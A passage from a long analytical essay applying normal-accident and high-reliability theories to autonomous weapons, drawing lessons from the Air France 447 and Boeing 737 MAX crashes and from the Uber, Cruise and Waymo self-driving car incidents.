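1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident is 1 per cent after 100 uses, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after 50,000. With *p* at one in a billion, an accident is still inevitable given unlimited time, but the chance of one within 50,000 uses is only one in 20,000. Perrow's conclusion therefore applies both to a weapon that kills the wrong people every month and to one that would do so once in a thousand years. Scharre acknowledges that nobody can accurately predict the rate in advance. Williams and Yampolskiy cite researchers who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the expected wait for an accident is much longer than the system's working life.

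The formula also assumes *p* stays the same. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year as the operators learn. The chance that they ever have an accident is then only about 19 per cent. For accidents to be inevitable, the risk must stop falling at some level above zero, or at least fall very slowly. Perrow's point about safeguards is a reason to expect this, but it doesn't prove it for any particular weapon.

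An accident does not always become a catastrophe. After the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because conditions such as the wind or the time of day were different. Perrow takes this as evidence that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. That is less reassuring for weapons, which carry explosives and search for targets. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly write that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous by increasing the possible harm, not by failing in new ways.

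### Applying the theory to autonomous weapons

In 2016 Scharre and UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre argues that many modern weapons are as complex as airliners or nuclear plants and, unlike those, face an enemy trying to make them fail. He makes an exception for extremely simple autonomous weapons, whose risks may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings.

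UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled, and thinks machine learning will make this worse. Because trained networks are opaque, faults may interact without anyone noticing. UNIDIR also repeats Perrow's warning that backups can hide what is going on and encourage people to take more risks.

Scharre and UNIDIR both stretch the theory in their choice of examples. Scharre discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a normal accident, and UNIDIR cites the shuttles and the Chernobyl reactor. Perrow says that neither Challenger nor Chernobyl was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that were clearly avoidable. These cases therefore can't show that accidents happen however careful people are, but they do show that organisations with every reason to be careful sometimes aren't, which may be the more useful warning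 for an army.

Scharre proposes combining people and machines so that a person can stop a failing weapon. UNIDIR doubts that this is enough, for reasons much like Bainbridge's. To handle the unexpected, the operator needs an accurate idea of how the machine behaves, which is hard to form when the machine is complex. A commander may also order radio silence to surprise the enemy, and then nobody can watch the weapon.

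Much of UNIDIR's evidence comes from aviation. It shows that teams of people and machines fail, and does not establish that they fail more often than a person or a machine alone. But UNIDIR claims only that such teams are insufficient to prevent accidents, and the Patriot shootdowns are enough to support that.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) looked at organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. They studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which took place under the most extreme conditions of any activity their group had examined. Nobody on a carrier knows every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely, so the crew divides the work among small groups. The ship's formal hierarchy is steep, but Rochlin and colleagues found it surprisingly flexible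 from day to day.

According to later research in this tradition, such high-reliability organisations train constantly, study their near misses, keep backups and let experienced people on the spot make decisions. These practices are meant to resolve a dilemma Perrow posed. Tight coupling calls for decisions from the top, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity calls for decisions from the people closest to the problem. A crew with shared goals and habits may be able to meet both needs.

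Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI systems in high-risk uses must together work as a high-reliability organisation. This is harder with an autonomous weapon than on an aircraft carrier, where the deck crew can see a jet coming in badly and wave it off. The crew of a drone with no radio link cannot see what it does after launch, however well they have trained.

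The carrier evidence also has weaknesses. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert aircraft in bad weather without much consequence. This made operations loosely coupled, so a good record there doesn't contradict Perrow. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, and not the whole ship or fleet.

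In war, speed and the mission compete with safety. The Gettysburg was escorting a carrier in combat when it shot down one of that carrier's own jets in 2024. Good habits can also lapse quickly. American nuclear submarines have an excellent safety record, but in 2001 the USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. Crew members whose job was to question their captain had not done so. APSF (2003), a newsletter on the safety of anaesthesia, describes the crew as losing its culture of reliability within hours.

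Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow. They think he is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts, and none of these needs to add complexity. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This seems the best objection to the word "inevitable", although Perrow himself recommends simpler and looser designs. The remaining dispute is over how often an army would accept the loss of performance from such designs.

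### Sagan's near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book The Limits of Safety, using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. Organisations that handle these weapons have especially strong reasons to be reliable. By Perrow's account, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and units often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made things worse, because each had its own interests to protect.

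*Machine Failing* describes a near miss in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. A better safety culture might not have prevented that coincidence. An army also cannot make such a system as safe as possible because, as UNIDIR points out, it wants the weapons ready to launch at very short notice.

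The safety record is only partly reassuring, even though people caught every one of these errors and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 47 per cent chance (0.99^75) of getting through 75 years without one. The record rules out a high risk, but it can't be used to tell a tiny risk from one that most people would find intolerable. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them, and they suggest that the margin of safety was sometimes thin.

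Part of the disagreement may come from observing organisations at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to reconcile the theories using "practical drift", a term from Scott Snook's study of the Black Hawk shootdown. An organisation starts out following its procedures closely. People then find quicker ways to do their own part, nothing goes wrong, and daily practice gradually departs from the written rules. When the parts suddenly have to work closely together, their practices are no longer compatible. The same organisation can therefore look highly reliable in its early years and like a case of a normal accident to someone investigating afterwards. Armies with new autonomous weapons should be wary of treating a few years without an accident as proof of safety.

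### Ding's explanation

Perrow and his critics mostly examine systems that are already in use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that many military software accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. Under the usual "waterfall" method, they set the requirements, then design, build and test the system. Soldiers first try the software near the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, confusing displays and known hazards remain, and developers never hear how crews will really use the system.

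Ding tests this by process tracing. For each case, he works out what evidence to expect under each explanation, then looks for it in declassified documents, archived discussions and interviews with contractors and officers. A known fault counts strongly in favour of his explanation if better training could not have overcome it and it did not add complexity. He chose accidents that other writers had already explained with the older theories, which makes the test harder for his own.

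- **The Vincennes.** In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, fought for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost, so the crew had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle. The Navy's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times and RCA not once.
- **The Patriot.** Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or taught crews about it. Ding accepts that the loss of the Hornet, which began with a false track, fits Perrow's theory better.
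- **The John McCain.** Sailors regularly disabled the destroyer's touch-screen steering to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on such controls. The captain, who did not understand some of the automatic functions, used a backup mode that removed safeguards.
- **The Kabul airlift.** The US Air Force planned the 2021 evacuation with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with users. When 2,627 flights overloaded it, they made several repairs within 12 hours.

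The cases show convincingly that some faults were foreseeable and not the crew's doing. They don't show how many accidents a different way of developing software would prevent. Perrow complains that investigators who find two conditions at a wrecked plant blame those conditions without checking plants that had both but no accident. The same objection applies here, because Ding doesn't examine software that was developed by the waterfall method and worked well. His only contrasting case is Kabul, which involved a planning tool and a single 17-day operation. He acknowledges that the benefit is unproven over longer periods, and that continuous changes may not suit nuclear command systems.

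### What follows from each explanation

| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where accidents begin | Small failures that combine in unforeseen ways | Poor habits and training among the users | Decisions made years before use |
| What would support it | Careful organisations still have serious accidents | Careful organisations have far fewer accidents with similar systems | Investigators find known faults that nobody fixed |
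| What to do | Simplify, loosen the links, or give the system up | Train, study near misses, let experienced people decide | Involve users from the first design |

An army could follow most of this advice at once. Ding argues that bad development can produce needlessly complex systems, or leave a good crew with software it can't make safe. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) also focuses on development, and proposes that engineers look early on for possible misunderstandings between a person and an autonomous system, which may work at very different speeds.

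High-reliability researchers and Perrow disagree mainly about backups, which the researchers favour and Perrow distrusts. For recognition software, the evidence seems to support a position between the two, since voting among several programs reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. The Patriot standby rule that contributed to the loss of the Hornet, however, is the kind of safeguard Perrow distrusts.

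### Cheap drones in large numbers

A small drone that flies out, looks for a tank and blows itself up has few of the features that worried Perrow. Its camera feeds its detector, which feeds the guidance software, much like an assembly line. Nobody has time to intervene during the final dive, but the failure ends with the explosion. Such a drone is closer to a dam than to a nuclear plant. UNIDIR would object that the trained network inside it is not simple, which is a fair point because poor understanding is one of Perrow's signs of complexity. Even so, if the network mistakes a harvester for a tank, that one component's failure is enough to cause an accident.

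This only means that the weapon's accidents will mostly be ordinary ones, which Perrow considers preventable but far more frequent. Horowitz and colleagues think error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications, and finding tanks in open country is not a narrow application.

In a large fleet of drones, even rare errors become frequent, and shared software can make many drones fail together. But 1,000 drones that never communicate are still loosely coupled, so one drone's failure is unlikely to spread to the others. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed because of the way they stored dates, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

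Connecting the drones, however, can let one mistake spread. Suppose that they share their detections, and that each lowers its threshold near a reported tank because tanks travel together. If one drone reports a harvester as a tank, its neighbours lower their thresholds, mistake other harvesters for tanks and report those too. If each false report leads on average to 0.5 more, one mistake grows to about two in total. At 0.9 it grows to ten, and at 1 or above the false reports may continue until there are no drones or harvesters left. Every drone has followed its instructions, and testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the problem. This would be a system accident in Perrow's sense, even though the drones cost only a few hundred dollars each.

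An army can avoid it by leaving the drones unconnected or by having them share only their positions, though they will then miss some tanks. Ding's advice is harder to follow. Drone makers can quickly learn that a drone misses tanks, because soldiers at the front will complain. But if a drone without a radio link hits a harvester, the soldiers and the developers may never find out.

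## The comparison with aircraft autopilots

Airliners are also complex, yet their accidents have become rare as computers have taken over more of the flying. People who think autonomous weapons could be safer than soldiers can cite this record to support their view.

1. Automation has made flying safer.
2. Autonomous weapons resemble aircraft autopilots in the respects that matter for safety.
3. So autonomy can make weapons safer.

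Scharre describes the first premise as one of two common intuitions about autonomous systems. The other is that robots will run amok, and he thinks both have some basis. People who use the argument rarely state the second premise, which is much weaker than the first.

### How much of the safety record is due to automation

According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal. Numbers this small can vary widely from year to year, but the fatal accident rate fell by more than a third over a longer period, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. These figures exclude military flights.

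IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, attributes the recent fall to global standards and collaboration based on safety data. IATA does not estimate how much automation contributed, and nobody could calculate that from these figures. Airliners already had autopilots in 2012, so the introduction of autopilots can't explain the fall, although better cockpit software and warnings may have contributed.

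Differences between airlines suggest that causes other than autopilots matter a great deal. Over the past five years, African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million jet flights and North Asian airlines had 0.14, although jets everywhere have broadly similar autopilots. The ratio of nearly 40 to one is rough because it depends on a few accidents a year. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. Audited airlines may also be richer and use better airports, so the audit may not explain the whole gap.

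Automation could still have lowered the accident rate for every airline. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground. Most of these happen during take-off, landing or taxiing, when pilots usually do more of the handling themselves. We would expect this pattern if autopilots worked well, but cruising is also the easiest part of a flight. The first premise is probably true, but the safety record comes from automation combined with trained crews, maintenance and outside inspection.

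### What an autopilot does

The crew gives an autopilot an altitude, a heading or a route, and the autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to follow it. A much simplified rule for holding an altitude is

nose-up command = a × (target altitude − measured altitude) − b × rate of climb,

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that engineers choose. If the aircraft is level but 50 feet too low, the rule raises the nose a little. As the aircraft climbs, the second term reduces the command, so that the aircraft levels off instead of overshooting. The autopilot repeats the calculation many times a second, and each new altitude reading shows whether the last command worked.

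A weapon's guidance software steers in much the same way as an autopilot, so the comparison suits the final step of an attack fairly well, but it suits the choice of target badly. Instruments can measure altitude but not whether a vehicle is a tank, and once the software has labelled a harvester as a tank, new readings don't correct the label. An autopilot also doesn't choose its destination, and in that respect it resembles a semi-autonomous weapon.

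### Why an autopilot rarely meets a surprise

An airliner flies through mostly empty sky, and air traffic controllers keep it away from other aircraft. It carries several sensors for each important quantity, so its computers can compare the readings. If the readings conflict, or the aircraft leaves the conditions the autopilot can handle, the autopilot disconnects and two trained pilots take over.

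Regulators also require manufacturers to work out in advance what could go wrong. In American and European practice, engineers sort possible failures by their consequences. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If the average flight in 2025 lasted two and a half hours, airlines flew about 97 million hours that year, so a function that just met the stricter limit would cause a catastrophe about once in ten years. Engineers rely largely on calculation to show that a design meets that limit, because they can't run a billion hours of test flights.

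After an aircraft enters service, pilots and airlines report incidents that did no harm, so investigators can learn from a failure before it kills anyone. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976, and the regulator usually doesn't punish pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders.

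The aircraft's computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The fault recognition worked as its designers intended, because the autopilot could not safely rely on contradictory speeds.

The co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within about ten seconds. After 11 seconds his colleague correctly said that they had lost the airspeed readings. But the aircraft kept climbing, to about 38,000 feet, and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around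 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The bad airspeed readings had lasted at most 61 seconds. If the pilots had kept pitch and thrust roughly steady for that minute, they would probably have reached Paris. The established procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on setting pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. They had never practised it at high altitude or flown by hand there in training. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation deprives operators of this kind of practice.

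The cockpit made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message clearly told the pilots. The stall warning depended on the angle at which the wings met the air, and the system treated its readings of that angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. So the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which may have led him to think he was making things worse.

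Scharre cites the crash as an example of automation too opaque for its users, which fits these findings. He also cites it as a case of people trusting automation too little and intervening unnecessarily. That seems wrong, because the autopilot had already disconnected and somebody had to fly the aircraft.

A weapon's ability to detect its own fault and hand control to a person therefore solves only part of the problem. Aircraft designers could also have programmed a fallback in which the software held a steady pitch and thrust for a minute. This does not require an airspeed reading, and software cannot be startled as a pilot can.

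### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software did not detect the fault. The function involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), works while pilots fly by hand, so it isn't an autopilot. It lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the main wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

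The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), describes what happened when that sensor kept giving a falsely high reading.

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. A pilot pressed a switch to move the stabiliser back, then released it.
3. The release reset MCAS, and five seconds later it moved the stabiliser down again by a fixed amount, whatever position the stabiliser was already in.

Suppose each MCAS command moved the stabiliser ten units and the pilots then moved it back eight. After ten rounds, the stabiliser would be 20 units from where it started. In the real aircraft, repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not counter it with the elevator, the control surface they normally use to raise the nose.

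Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2019). It hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's transport investigators. Somebody had miscalibrated a sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, and Ethiopia's transport minister said the left sensor had failed immediately after take-off, according to the country's news agency, ENA (2022).

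The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had no reading that would have revealed its error, whereas the 737 MAX had a second sensor to compare with the first. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was meant to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

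This design had passed certification. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* summarises the Indonesian investigators' finding that the use of a single sensor met every requirement because of assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. Those assumptions followed industry guidance but turned out to be wrong. The French investigators had found the same weakness after Flight 447. Engineers had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major" because they expected pilots to keep control and quickly identify the problem. So the failure rates that regulators accept depend partly on assumptions about how people will act in the first minute of confusion.

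Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews. The Indonesian report names nine contributing factors, which, according to AIN's summary, include poor cockpit teamwork and maintenance lapses as well as the design. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the single probable cause. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the crew's handling of the emergency should also count as a cause. Both crews might have done better, but it is hard to put most of the blame on them when the same software overwhelmed two crews within five months.

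### Whether anyone can take over

A fully autonomous weapon has no one to take over. The three crashes, in which pilots were present and failed, don't show how much that matters, because accident reports leave out crews that recover. The French investigators mention that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed readings, evidently without crashing. Nobody knows how many accidents pilots prevent, so the airlines' record can't be used to predict how safe the same automation would be without them.

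Supervised weapons still have a person overseeing them, but that person is usually in a worse position than a pilot. Pilots are inside the machine and can feel it shake. The crew of Flight 447 had more than four minutes to respond, while a ship's crew facing a fast missile may have less than one. Pilots also risk their own lives if they ignore a fault, whereas drone operators usually risk someone else's.

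### Whether a safe state exists

Weapons sometimes have an advantage over airliners when something fails. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying after almost any failure, whereas a drone looking for tanks can usually abandon the search.

MCAS is the closer comparison. The aircraft can fly without it, so if the sensors disagree, switching MCAS off is safer than guessing which sensor is right. Designers could likewise withdraw a drone's permission to attack when its camera and thermal sensor conflict. Missile defences are again the exception, since holding fire may let a missile through.

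### Whether somebody is trying to deceive the system

Aviation's safety methods were developed mainly to deal with wear, weather and honest mistakes. Engineers can estimate how often ice will block an airspeed probe because icing is not deliberate. An enemy who finds a decoy that works can keep using it, which makes a failure rate per flight hour nearly meaningless.

Civil aviation is now gaining some experience of deception. IATA reports that satellite-navigation jamming incidents were 67 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and spoofing incidents 193 per cent higher. Jamming blocks the signal, and a receiver can usually detect the loss. Spoofing is harder to detect because it supplies a false position that may look normal. An airliner can compare that position with its motion sensors, radio beacons and controllers' radar. IATA believes these backups still support safe operations, but it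 wants better tools for pilots and an end to the interference.

Weapon designers can copy these cross-checks for navigation, but the checks will be less effective for recognising targets, because an enemy can build a decoy to fool several sensors at once. UNIDIR also lists "behavioural hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable reactions, among the possible causes of failure. Predictability makes an airliner safer because controllers depend on it, but in a weapon it helps the enemy.

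### Whether people see and report errors

People notice within hours when an airliner fails to arrive. After Flight 447 disappeared, investigators searched the Atlantic and recovered its recorders 23 months later from a depth of 3,900 metres. The data recorder held about 1,300 kinds of measurement, which showed what the pilots had done.

Even this system has gaps. IATA found that states had properly completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. Reports can also lead to changes too slowly. Airbus and Air France had studied earlier losses of airspeed readings and decided to fit a different probe, but the first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. Europe's regulator had also reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

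A weapon's errors are much easier to miss than an autopilot's, and its operators may even count a mistaken strike on a harvester as a success. Secrecy also stops armies from sharing what they learn, since an enemy could exploit a known fault, whereas rival airlines all benefit from a warning about a faulty probe.

Armies could still copy aviation's near-miss reporting for drones that return. Each drone could save an image of every object that scored just below its threshold, say between 0.7 and 0.8 when the threshold is 0.8. Analysts could count how many were tractors. That would give the army some warning before it lowered the threshold or sent the drone somewhere with more tractors, although the count would miss harvesters that scored 0.95.

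### What weapons designers could take from the repairs

Weapons designers can probably learn more from the changes to the 737 MAX than from the airlines' accident rate. MCAS now compares both sensors. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control. A separate monitor compares the flight computers and blocks wrong stabiliser commands. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

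Limiting MCAS to one activation is much like having a weapon fire once and then wait. The FAA's rule about the crew is harder to apply to weapons, because an air-defence battery that fires unless somebody stops it is designed to depend on a quick human reaction for safety.

The regulator was slow to learn the value of that rule. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser malfunctioned, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, and cleared it to fly again only after 20 months and more than 60,000 hours of its own work. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime, but an army at war that depended on one type of drone would probably send it back out with a partial repair.

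## The comparison with self-driving cars

A self-driving car must continuously work out whether the object ahead is a person, a bicycle or a plastic bag. It does this with software that learned from examples, on streets where nobody controls what appears next. An autopilot never has to do this, so cars are a closer comparison than airliners for target selection, the part of an attack least like an autopilot's work.

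Recognition errors have opposite consequences for cars and weapons, though, because a car recognises objects to avoid them and a weapon does so to hit them. A car that fails to detect a person may kill that person, while a weapon that fails to detect a tank usually does no harm. If the software reports a person or a tank that isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily but the weapon attacks. A car can also steer around any solid object without identifying it correctly, whereas a weapon that hunts tanks has to identify its target.

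### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had mapped the route in advance, and its test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did.

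The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go. It based this prediction on a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane, and on the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

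| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
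| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Software needs at least two positions to detect that somebody is moving sideways. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it relabelled her, so it usually treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

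Uber's software predicted the collision with the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than the design permitted. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked the hazard. Only after that second did the software alert the person in the driver's seat. It also planned a gentle slowdown, because the design allowed maximum braking only when that could still prevent a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

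The wrong predictions contributed more to the crash than the delay did. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could slow down, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped within those limits in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been just in time.

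Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On this trip she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its failure to guard against the inattention that reliable automation tends to produce.

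Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

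The driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But it kept changing its label for the same object, a warning sign that the Patriot battery lacked when it shot down the Tornado. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. A designer could also have made the car slow down when the label kept changing. A weapon could likewise hold fire on anything whose label keeps changing, but this would not protect a harvester that the software consistently labels as a tank.

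### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

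Cruise (2024) published a review it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm. The rough sequence of events below is based on the parts that are not blacked out.

1. The software had an inaccurate estimate of where the pedestrian was, and wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car.
2. After a side collision, its programmed response was to pull over into the outermost lane. For a collision of the kind that had really happened, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.
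3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for a better place to stop.
4. The car moved off, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement and a wheel spun.
5. The software registered that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact.

This is a well-documented case of a machine that did not recognise its own fault. The software correctly detected a collision but misidentified the type, which made its safety response harmful. A side camera recorded the pedestrian's legs from the collision until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent found no broken hardware or software.

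A separate monitor can limit the harm from a fault that it can't identify. The car finally stopped because of a crude check that compared its wheels. This check could not detect that a woman was under the car, but it did not depend on the cameras or on the wrong estimate of her position. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examines the same material more critically. He points out that the car had sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software then tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them. After the impact, the car did not wait for advice and was already pulling over when remote assistants in Arizona connected,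 within about five seconds.

Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her either. That is plausible, since she landed in the taxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before it reached her. But Exponent also calculated that braking at that instant would have prevented the contact. No person could have reacted so fast, but a computer might have, and fast reactions are a large part of the case for driverless cars. Koopman complains that the review uses inconsistent standards, sometimes comparing the car with an ordinary driver and sometimes with an immature robot. Defenders of autonomous weapons could similarly promise better performance than any soldier's, then excuse an error because a soldier might have made it too.

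Exponent's engineers agreed with their critic about the dragging, accepting that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### How well driverless cars can do

Two bad crashes don't show how safe such cars are on average. The San Francisco crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise cars. Human drivers also set a low standard. Scharre notes they killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States alone, and he thinks even partial automation could save many lives.

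Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has the strongest public record. Its own researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had driven about 57 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had around 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They based the human figure on crash records from the areas where the cars operated.

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers can mislead if they drive on different roads or in different conditions. Suppose that people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive the same distance on both, so that their average is 2.5. A driverless fleet that has two per million miles on city streets has half the crash rate of people on the same streets, but a rate only 20 per cent below the human average. A mismatch can also favour the machine, for example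 if a company keeps its cars out of the snow and compares them with people who drive in it.

Waymo tried to compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, and a difference of 85 per cent is too large to dismiss as an artefact of the method. But the analysis is the company's own, and it covers too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths, which are far rarer than injuries. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car. The figures come from ordinary streets, while some of Waymo's most serious problems in 2026 were on freeways.

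A collision in January 2026 shows both the promise of self-driving cars and the difficulty of judging their safety. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that its model of a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, those figures mean the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy. But the model assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17, and a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down. Federal investigators are examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

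Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* considers a case in which self-driving cars cut road deaths by 90 per cent, but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remained. By Scharre's figure, about 27,000 more people would survive each year, and it would be hard to justify keeping the cars off the road. The same reasoning could support an autonomous weapon that made few mistakes, even if those mistakes looked absurd to any soldier.

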